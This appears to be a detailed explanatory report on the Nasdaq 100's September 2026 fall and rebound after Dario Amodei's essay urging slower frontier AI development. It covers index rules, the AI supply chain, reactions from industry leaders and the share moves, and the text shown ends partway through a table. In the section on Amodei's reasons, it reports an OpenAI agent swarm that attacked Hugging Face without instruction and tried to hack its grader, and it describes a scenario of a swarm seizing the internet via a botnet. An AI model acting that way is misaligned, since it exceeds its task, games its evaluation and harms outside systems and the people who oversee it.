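# The Nasdaq 100's fall and rebound after AI leaders' risk warnings, September 2026

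## What is the Nasdaq 100, and what state were AI shares in before September 2026?

The Nasdaq 100 is an index of about 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. On Monday 14 September 2026 it fell to a six-week low. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable AI models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had backed him. By 25 September the index had recovered and set a new record. How much the warnings explain these moves depends partly on what the index contains and what had already happened to AI shares that year.

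### How the index works

The Nasdaq 100 combines many share prices into one number, weighting each company roughly in proportion to its market value (share price times number of shares). A $4 trillion company therefore moves the index far more than a $100 billion one. Under the rules applied since 1 May, the index includes only companies with their main US listing on Nasdaq's own exchange and excludes financial companies (Nasdaq, 2026). These rules largely explain the index's tilt to technology, because many of the biggest US technology companies list on Nasdaq and there are no banks or insurers to dilute their weight.

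Nasdaq did not cap the weight of individual members until December 1998, according to *An evolving index for an evolving market*, a history of the index by the fund company Invesco. Under the current rules, Nasdaq checks every quarter whether any company makes up more than 24% of the index, and if so cuts the weights until no company exceeds 20%. If the companies with more than 4.5% each then add up to 48% or more, it reduces their combined weight to 40%. For example, six companies with 9% each would total 54%. After the adjustment each would have about 6.7%, and the other members would share the remaining 14 percentage points of the reduction. In December Nasdaq also applies a stricter test to individual securities. If the five largest together reach 40%, it cuts their combined weight to 38.5%.

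These limits are loose, because up to ten companies can each have a weight above 4.5% and together make up nearly half the index without triggering the 48% rule. If such a group made up 45% of the index and its shares fell 4% on average, the Nasdaq 100 would lose 1.8% even if no other member's share price changed.

The index normally holds a fixed number of shares of each company between quarterly reviews, so weights change with share prices. Chip shares rose much faster than the rest of the market in the first half of 2026, and by summer they had more weight in the index than at the start of the year. The September review took effect on Monday 21 September, one week after the fall, so the weights may have differed slightly between the fall and the rebound.

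Nasdaq weights companies by all their listed shares, including those that founders or other insiders never trade, whereas many indexes count only the freely tradable shares, or "free float". Under a new rule, explained in a July Q&A (Nasdaq, 2026), a company can count for at most three times the value of its free float. Nasdaq gives the example of a newly listed company worth $1 trillion that has floated 6% of its shares. Its float is worth $60 billion, so the company counts as $180 billion, which in March 2026 meant a weight of about 1%. Nasdaq introduced the cap alongside a "fast entry" rule, which normally lets a new listing that ranks among the 40 largest members join after 15 trading days instead of at least three months.

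The Nasdaq Composite is a different index from the Nasdaq 100. It covers nearly all the shares listed on the exchange, including those of small and financial companies, and news agencies often mean the Composite when they write "the Nasdaq". On 11 September the Composite closed at 26,333.04 (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026*, 2026), while the Nasdaq 100 closed above 29,000. A fall of 300 points would be 1.1% of the Composite and 1.0% of the Nasdaq 100, but calculating a percentage change from one index's close to the other's would produce a much larger error.

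### Who pays whom

"AI shares" is a loose label for companies at different points along one supply chain. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI, train the models. This takes enormous computing power, and developers rent much of it from Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which are called hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. This report groups Meta with them because it builds on the same scale. Developers also rent from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer companies that specialise in AI computing and often borrow to buy the chips.

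Hyperscalers and neoclouds fill their data centres with processors from chip designers, including Nvidia (the best known), Broadcom and AMD. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) manufactures chips for many of the designers, and Intel both designs and manufactures chips. Micron and Sandisk in the United States and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the memory chips that store the data. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials sell chipmaking machines to the factories.

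A dollar of AI spending can pass from a user to a developer, then to a data centre owner, a chip designer, and finally a factory and its suppliers. Orders become more erratic at each step. A data centre owner that expects slower growth can postpone buying next year's chips, and a factory with spare capacity may need no new machines. Share prices tend to fit this pattern on bad days. On 1 July, an index of chip shares lost 6.3%. Axios (2026) reported that KLA fell 12% that day, Applied Materials 10%, Lam Research 9.7%, and Sandisk and Micron 10.6% each. Companies that few people would call technology shares fell too, including the fibre-optic cable maker Corning, which lost 13.6%, and the machinery maker Caterpillar, which lost about 7%.

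The hyperscalers have large older businesses in advertising, software and retail, which for a long time could cover the cost of their data centres. In the second quarter of 2026, however, Alphabet's capital spending (long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) was $44.9 billion, while its operations brought in $39.1 billion of cash, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). That left free cash flow of about minus $5.8 billion. Alphabet has enough reserves to sustain this for some time, but neoclouds have no comparable older business to help fund their spending.

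The wider industry was borrowing to fill the gap. *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026), a Reuters report of 15 September carried by The Express Tribune, described AI companies as increasingly reliant on debt and "circular financing" while borrowing costs were rising. Circular financing means that a supplier funds its own customer. For example, a chip designer might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the developer, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

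This is not necessarily a problem, because the designer gets both a sale and a good investment if users later pay enough for the models. But if they pay less than hoped, the designer loses future orders and its stake loses value. Debt widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes, because a neocloud owes the same interest whether or not its data centres are full. Anything that makes investors doubt future demand for computing, including talk of deliberately slower development, therefore threatens these investments and loans as well as the next orders.

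### From the June records to the July slump

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which traders call SOX, tracks 30 of the world's biggest chipmakers and gives the clearest picture of the AI boom in share prices. It is separate from the Nasdaq 100, though some companies are in both. By mid-May it had gained more than 60% for the year, according to The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026), which also reported a drop of as much as 6.8% in one day, the largest fall within a session for over a year. The index then recovered and peaked on 22 June at double its level at the start of the year, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 董's *从ICU到KTV"！两级摇摆的"AI叙事"让投资者"心累* for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026) describes the strategy of those months as "buying anything with proximity to a GPU", the type of processor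 on which most AI models run.

The Nasdaq 100 had reached its record close on 2 June. Chip shares kept climbing for almost three more weeks, but the very large technology companies known as the Magnificent 7 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), which weigh heavily in the index, had by then lost momentum. The index still ended June near 30,280, according to the price ticker beside wallstreetONLINE's *Starkes Börsenhalbjahr mit Nasdaq-Rally* (2026).

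SOX lost 12% in the first two sessions of July, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has far less technology in it, hit a record. Investors were moving money out of chipmakers and into business software. By mid-July, after its worst week since the tariff shock of April 2025, SOX was 19% below its peak, according to Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks*. It was 24.5% below the peak on 28 July, according to Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory*, and 29% below at its low on 29 July.

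The Nasdaq 100 fell much less. On 28 July it closed 9.5% below its June record, just short of the 10% drop that traders call a correction. Chip shares caused much of the fall, together with weak Microsoft and Alphabet shares.

Vlastelica (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* that SOX fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and lost $2.2 trillion of market value. It closed at least 4% up or down on nearly half the trading days. Micron fell 29%, Intel 35% and TSMC 15%. Sandisk lost almost half its value, after rising 858% in the first six months of the year. Nvidia and Broadcom gained over the month, so the decline did not extend to all AI-related shares.

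Alphabet's negative cash flow made investors question how long the hyperscalers could keep spending. They also worried that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, threatened the position of American developers, and that cheap open models in general might need fewer data centres. The stock market debut of ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, suggested that memory chips might be less scarce than people had thought. Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers told Axios that the mood had changed to "let's look under some rocks and see what the risks are".

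Some people doubted that the selling made sense. Fortune (2026) pointed out on 28 July that memory prices were still rising. SK Hynix reported a sixfold rise in quarterly profit the next day, but its shares fell 19%. Amazon and Microsoft also confirmed that they would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the coming year.

Pessimists answered that good results now are a poor guide to results in two years' time, and memory chips are the best example. Micron's shares had roughly tripled in 2026 by 17 July, even after a bad start to the month. Yet its forward price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the profit per share expected over the next twelve months) had dropped from 7.9 to 5.7, according to Morningstar's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026), so expected profit must have roughly quadrupled. A ratio of 5.7 is very low and means that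 buyers did not trust the profit to last. They had reason to doubt it, since Micron's revenue had fallen 49% in its 2023 financial year. Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks told Vlastelica that profit margins were so far out of line with history that the question was when they would shrink.

Borrowed money made the falls worse. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when the shares behind a loan lose value. Small investors, by contrast, were buying. In the last week of July they put a record $12 billion into exchange-traded funds that hold chip shares. That was a quarter of all the money flowing into exchange-traded funds, although chip funds make up only 1% of the total. One favourite was a fund that triples the index's daily movement.

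### The eve of the slowdown call

SOX rose 8.3% in the last two sessions of July, which left it 23% below its peak. It recovered further after that, but at the end of September it was still 13% below its June high.

By Thursday, September 10, the S&P 500, the broad index of large US companies, had fallen four days in a row. Shares rebounded on Friday as oil prices eased, and nearly all of the Magnificent 7 rose. The makers of servers, the computers that fill data centres, gained the most. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) listed rises of 12.2% for Hewlett Packard Enterprise and 11.5% for Dell. The Nasdaq Composite still finished the week 0.7% lower, though it was up 13.3% for the year.

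The Nasdaq 100 rose 0.91% on the Friday and closed at 29,368.44. Both onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) and finanzen.ch's *Handel in New York* (2026) give this closing level, from which later moves are measured. One percent of it is about 294 points. The index was then about 3% below its level at the end of June and a little further below its record of 2 June. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, and the exchange did not reopen until Monday.

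## What did the AI leaders say on the weekend of 12 September?

The title of Amodei's essay echoes an earlier petition. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models.) The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the statement.

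A much blunter warning followed on Tuesday 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first big stage of building a model, almost entirely at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic in July. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI didn't understand what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic did but felt locked in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

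Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him within hours. He put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low.

Altman had also raised the possibility of a slowdown before the weekend. Bloomberg reported on Friday 11 September that he had told OpenAI's staff the company might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other developers (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

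### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate. He had seen little sense in a pause when other people proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

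He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model sooner, and safety work may not keep up.

The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet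 with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
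2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and face the problem of checking that the other side complies.

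Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and the second and third depend on other people. Amodei called on governments to require the first step of Anthropic's competitors too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops.

Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, outsiders would confirm that they had done so, and progress would "still seem fast".

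China limits how far the second step can go. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, Amodei wrote, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead is nine months, for example, the American companies can slow down by about nine months, which is less than the year or two he hoped for. Any longer slowdown would need China's agreement. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

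### Who backed the essay, and who did not

Amodei published at 10 a.m. New York time on Saturday 12 September, and within nine hours the heads of three rival AI companies had endorsed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, spoke first, at about 11 a.m. He quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." He then repeated his old view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, is a greater risk than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, as Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right*. Berkowitz calls the endorsement a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which the 2023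 letter shows isn't quite right.

Altman posted at 12:30 p.m.: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the subject intensively in recent weeks. He called the commitment to outside evaluators "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same", adding that there would be more to share soon. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the text of his post.

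At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". He was a little more guarded than the others: "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". His support had particular significance for investors because Alphabet is a hyperscaler as well as a developer, and its capital spending pays for a good part of the AI boom. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet also had listed shares that investors could sell on Monday.

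David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, spent Saturday arguing against a slowdown, which he said would let adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". (Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.) During a visit to Ireland, President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China, and on Monday 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech. This opposition was a serious obstacle because the second step of Amodei's plan needs the US government's help.

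Other politicians wanted to go further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Less than two months before the midterm elections, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests the companies may have seen a public change of course as their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

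### A warning, a call and a commitment

Many headlines that weekend did not distinguish between a warning of existential risk, a call to slow down, and a binding commitment to slow down, although these have very different consequences for a company that sells chips.

Four days before the essay, Coxon and Hubinger gave the plainest warnings of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was also a warning of this kind. Altman told Fortune that a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome was unacceptable. Amodei named loss of control among the dangers, but he gave a date only for the botnet scenario, which would be an economic disaster but would not cause human extinction.

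All four leaders supported the call to slow down, but none said by how much. Altman made the strongest statement about the current state of the technology. According to Oreskovic, he said he didn't think OpenAI could push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on the ability to monitor what models do. Asked why he did not sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen". It was unclear whether an agreement among them would stop some work entirely or only slow it, and who would check compliance.

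No AI leader made a binding commitment to slow down. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and OpenAI committed to doing the same. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any later agreement on speed because they can tell the public when a company breaks a promise, but no such agreement existed that weekend. OpenAI had delayed the launch of one model, Astra, the week before to strengthen its safeguards, but it could reverse that decision. On the Monday, several analysts doubted that any slowdown would happen.

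The two companies have since kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that by 15 October it had started to let in evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, on much the same terms as its own staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Amodei announced further voluntary measures in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

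### OpenAI postpones its stock-market listing

Investors had expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering, or IPO) in 2026, but Altman ruled this out for OpenAI that weekend. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". When the interviewer pressed him on whether the IPO would be in 2027 instead of 2026, he replied "I would say not 2026", as Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. News reports described this as a move to 2027, which is a fair reading, though Altman only excluded 2026.

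Fortune recorded the interview on Friday and released it on Saturday, so Altman was not responding to the essay. The delay was not entirely new either, as The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 for a listing that might value it at $1 trillion. The main consideration then was the market. SpaceX had just raised $85 billion in its IPO, and its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled.

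Altman now gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO, and said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about an apocalypse than about present problems. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and would have to wait longer to get any of it back. The delay also meant that a large customer of the chip trade would not raise money from the public that year.

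Anthropic did not follow, and its Nasdaq listing reportedly remained on schedule for the autumn, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

### Was Amodei serving his own company?

That difference is central to the criticism by Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published by Tech Policy Press on 17 September. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in the race that Amodei wanted to slow, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing an IPO while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would oblige its rivals to adopt practices it already has.

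Karpf's more detailed objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe, whereas Anthropic can remove its evaluators. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn, Karpf expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs eventually. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as the engineers, they are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its compliant auditor, Arthur Andersen.

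Other critics thought a slowdown could help the labs commercially, but didn't call the proposal a trick. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a race costing billions may be a poor sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the call might be sincere, but thought the labs would also benefit from time to work off the "overhangs" that rapid progress had created.

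Amodei had expected some of this. He wrote that Anthropic had always studied the risks and argued for regulation, even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". He could also point out that Anthropic took the first step without waiting for anyone else. This is a reasonable defence of his sincerity, which Karpf doesn't dispute, but a weaker answer on self-interest. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown in which nobody loses ground suits whichever company is ahead. But that company might do even better by continuing to race, so the commercial motive could favour either course.

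A month later, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answered the cruder theory that the companies invent dangers to lift their share prices or shut out competitors. Many of the leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. This is good evidence that the fear is real and not confined to people with shares to sell, but it doesn't address Karpf's point about who should enforce the rules. Anthropic answered part of that objection in October, when it stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and that METR would publish its findings, but Anthropic still decided whether to grant access.

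## How far did the Nasdaq 100 fall on 14 and 15 September?

The Nasdaq 100 lost 430 points, or 1.5%, over the Monday and Tuesday after Amodei's essay. Press reports on those two days also give falls of 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.6%, which are all correct but refer to different moments or to the Nasdaq Composite.

| New York time | Nasdaq 100 | Change from previous close | Change from Friday's close | Nasdaq Composite |
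|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 September, close | 29,368.44 | +0.91% | – | 26,333.04 |
| Monday 14 September, about 10 a.m. | 29,004 | −1.24% | −1.24% | |
| Monday 14 September, close | 29,127.16 | −0.82% | −0.82% | 26,186.41 (−0.56%) |
| Tuesday 15 September, about 10 a.m. | 29,126 | almost unchanged | −0.83% | |
| Tuesday 15 September, close | 28,938 | −0.65% | −1.47% | 25,981.57 (−0.78%) |

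### Monday, from Seoul to New York

Asian investors could trade on the news first, because it was still Sunday evening in New York when the Seoul exchange opened on Monday morning. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, fell sharply, and most of the leading Asian exchanges closed lower.

European shares were already down in the morning. The Euro Stoxx 50, an index of 50 large companies in the euro area, closed 1.0% lower, and investors in Europe tended to avoid technology shares, according to *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), a market report from the Austrian news agency APA. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen less by its own close that day. This may be partly because the main European exchanges close at 11.30 a.m. New York time, so their closing prices could not reflect the American afternoon.

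At 10 a.m. in New York, half an hour after the market opened, the Nasdaq 100 stood at 29,004, 364 points below Friday's close, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Sorgen belasten Wall Street* (2026). That more than erased Friday's 265-point gain, which the German agency called a "Strohfeuer", a flash in the pan. The S&P 500 was down 0.52% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average only 0.25%, so the selling was concentrated in technology from the start. A Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune put the early fall at 1.2%, to a six-week low. The day's low must have been 29,004 or less.

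The indexes had risen from their lows by midday, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer* (2026), and the Dow traded above Friday's close for a while. The Nasdaq 100 finished at 29,127.16, as BÖRSE ONLINE, a German investment magazine, reported. It had regained 123 of the 364 points, or about a third of the early loss. The S&P 500 closed 0.48% lower and the Dow 0.29% lower, both close to their 10 a.m. levels. Almost all of the improvement between 10 a.m. and the close was therefore in the Nasdaq 100, although headlines saying the market "pared" its losses are accurate.

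### Tuesday

Most of the leading Asian and European exchanges closed lower again on Tuesday. Half an hour after the New York opening, the Nasdaq 100 stood at 29,126, one point below Monday's close, according to dpa-AFX's *Wall Street sinkt erneut* (2026). It then slid for much of the day and closed at 28,938, down 0.65%, as BÖRSE ONLINE reported. On Monday, by contrast, the whole loss had come in the first half hour, and the index had then recovered some of it.

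The Dow was down 0.65% at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and closed down 0.63%, more than twice Monday's loss. The Nasdaq 100 lost less than it had on Monday, and several large chip shares rose. So the selling was spread more widely across the market on the second day, which matters for working out what caused it.

From Friday's close to Tuesday's, the Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.3%, and the S&P 500 and the Dow 0.9% each. By Wednesday morning the Nasdaq 100 had risen to 29,153, according to dpa-AFX's *Tech-Werte in den USA erholen sich vor Zinsentscheid klar* (2026). That was above its close on both Monday and Tuesday.

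### Did the six-week low hold at the close?

An index's intraday low is the lowest level it reaches during a day's trading, and the index can close well above it. Many investors pay more attention to closing lows, because a level that lasts for a few minutes may reflect only a few rushed orders.

The index hit a six-week low during trading on Monday but closed higher, at 29,127.16. That was 24 points above its close on Thursday 10 September, which BÖRSE ONLINE reported as 29,103.51.

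Tuesday's close of 28,938 was a six-week low. Reuters reported that a 1.2% fall from Friday's close had taken the index to its lowest level for six weeks, which works out at about 29,016. If that is right, the index had not closed below 29,016 in those six weeks, because a closing level is also a level at which the index traded. Tuesday's close was 78 points lower.

The six-week low was less severe than it sounds. At the beginning of August, six weeks before 14 September, the index was climbing out of its July slump. On 28 July it had closed 9.5% below its June record, which puts it somewhere between 27,400 and 27,800. Tuesday's close was still more than 1,000 points higher than that. The index had closed only slightly above 29,100 on the Thursday before the essay, so a fall of 0.3% from that level was enough to produce a six-week low.

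### Why the reports give different figures

The Nasdaq 100 is easily confused with the Nasdaq Composite. Xinhua reported that the Composite fell 146.62 points, or 0.56%, on Monday, and gave no figure for the Nasdaq 100. The German agency dpa-AFX reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.82% that day, and called it the "technologielastige Auswahlindex" (the selective, technology-heavy index). The Austrian agency APA published nearly the same text but applied that phrase to the Composite and its 0.56% loss. The description only suits the Nasdaq 100.

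On Tuesday the Composite lost 0.78%, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen tiefer, hohe Ölpreise belasten vor Fed* (2026), more than the Nasdaq 100, which lost 0.65%. Combining Monday's figure for the Composite with Tuesday's for the Nasdaq 100 would give a two-day fall of about 1.2%, which matches Reuters' figure for Monday morning only by coincidence.

The Nasdaq 100 was down 1.2% in early trading, when Reuters measured it, and 0.82% at the close six hours later. The Express Tribune published the Reuters story on 15 September, hours after the New York exchanges had closed, so its readers learned of the 1.2% fall after part of it had reversed.

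The 1.5% comes from The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (2026), which gives it as the index's drop "between Sep 14 and 15". Read literally, this could mean the change from Monday's close to Tuesday's, but that was only 0.65%. The figure fits if the starting point is Friday's close:

(29,368.44 − 28,938) ÷ 29,368.44 = 430.44 ÷ 29,368.44 = 1.47%

### What the $600 billion means

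The Business Times also reported that the two-day fall erased more than $600 billion of market value. If $600 billion was 1.5% of what the companies in the index were worth, the whole was worth

$600 billion ÷ 0.015 = $40,000 billion, or $40 trillion.

The more exact 1.47% gives about $41 trillion, and "more than" $600 billion would make it slightly higher. These figures are rounded, so the estimate can't be more precise than about $40 trillion.

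The percentage fall in the index is close to, but not exactly, the percentage fall in the companies' combined value, because Nasdaq's caps make some companies count for less than their full market value. Suppose the caps give a $4 trillion company the weight of a $3 trillion one. If its shares fall 1%, its owners lose $40 billion, but the index moves as if they had lost $30 billion.

By this calculation, one index point was worth roughly $1.4 billion. Monday's loss was therefore about $340 billion and Tuesday's about $260 billion. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the loss was briefly around $500 billion.

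Market value counts every share at the latest price, including shares that nobody sold that day. If a company has 10 billion shares and the price falls from $100 to $98, its market value drops by $20 billion, even if only 50 million shares changed hands. The fall in market value was therefore not money leaving the market. The loss is real for anyone who has to sell or has borrowed against the shares, but a rise in the price restores the market value just as quickly.

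### How large was the fall by the standards of 2026?

The fall was ordinary for the index as a whole. On Thursday 10 September, two days before the essay, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 1.08%, more than on either Monday or Tuesday. At $1.4 billion a point, that drop cost shareholders about $440 billion. In a $40 trillion index, even a 0.5% move on a dull day adds or removes $200 billion, so a loss in the hundreds of billions is not in itself a sign of panic.

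Some other September sessions give a rough yardstick. Besides the fall on the 10th, the index rose 0.91% on the 11th and 0.67% on the 18th, and fell 0.85% on the 23rd, according to onvista. The typical size of these four movements is about 0.9%. (This is the root mean square: square each figure, take the average, then take the square root.) Over two days, movements sometimes add up and sometimes cancel out. If one day's movement is independent of the next, which is roughly true of share indexes, the typical movement over two days is √2 times as large as over one:

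0.9% × √2 ≈ 1.3%

The actual two-day fall, 1.5%, was only slightly larger. If daily movements followed a bell curve of this width, the index would fall at least this much in about one two-day period in eight, or several times a quarter.

Four sessions are a small sample from a volatile month, and the fall would look more unusual compared with a calm month. But the sample also leaves out September's largest moves. The index closed at 29,644.17 on Friday 18 September and at about 30,730 on Tuesday 22 September, based on Wednesday's figures. That two-session gain of 3.7% was about two and a half times as large as the fall on the 14th and 15th.

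By 28 July, the Nasdaq 100's percentage loss in the summer slump was more than six times its loss after the essay.

Despite the fall, the Nasdaq 100 rose 0.9% over the week of the slowdown call, onvista reported, while the Dow lost 1.7%. Reuters had written on the Monday that AI-linked shares "plunged worldwide" and called the warnings the starkest threat yet to the heavy investment in the industry. "Plunged" fits some of the chip shares, several of which lost more than 7% that day, but not the index, where gains in other companies offset much of the loss.

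## Which AI shares fell, which rose, and why?

Every chip share in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) fell on Monday 14 September, and the index closed 5.86% lower. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, three of the biggest buyers of AI chips, rose by 2% to 3% the same day. So investors were selling shares in the companies that equip data centres while buying shares in most of the companies that pay for them.

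### Monday's movements, group by group

The table ranks the main groups roughly from largest loss to largest gain. Most closing figures come from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Most morning figures come from 钛媒体's *美股开盘*, which recorded prices just after the opening. The hyperscalers' morning figures come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), which reported them shortly before noon.

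| Group | Share | Monday morning (intraday) | Monday close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical parts and cable | Corning | below −9% | −13.7% |
| | Coherent | below −8% | −12.7% |
| | Lumentum | below −8% | about −10% |
| Chipmaking and testing machines | Teradyne | | −13.3% |
| | Lam Research | −7.5% | below −8% |
| | ASML | −6.1% | below −7% |
| | Applied Materials | | below −7% |
| Chip designers and makers | Arm | −9.6% | −9.7% |
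| | Marvell | nearly −9% | −7.3% |
| | Intel | −7.0% | −5.6% |
| | Broadcom | −3.8% | −4.8% |
| | AMD | −5.2% | −4.4% |
| | Nvidia | −3.3% | −3.4% |
| Memory and storage | SK Hynix (US-listed shares) | −7.3% | −7.6% |
| | Micron | −6.7% | −5.3% |
| | Sandisk | −6.0% | −5.0% |
| | Seagate | | −3.0% |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon | −1.6% | −1.3% |
| | Microsoft | +1.6% | +2.0% |
| | Meta | +1.4% | +2.7% |
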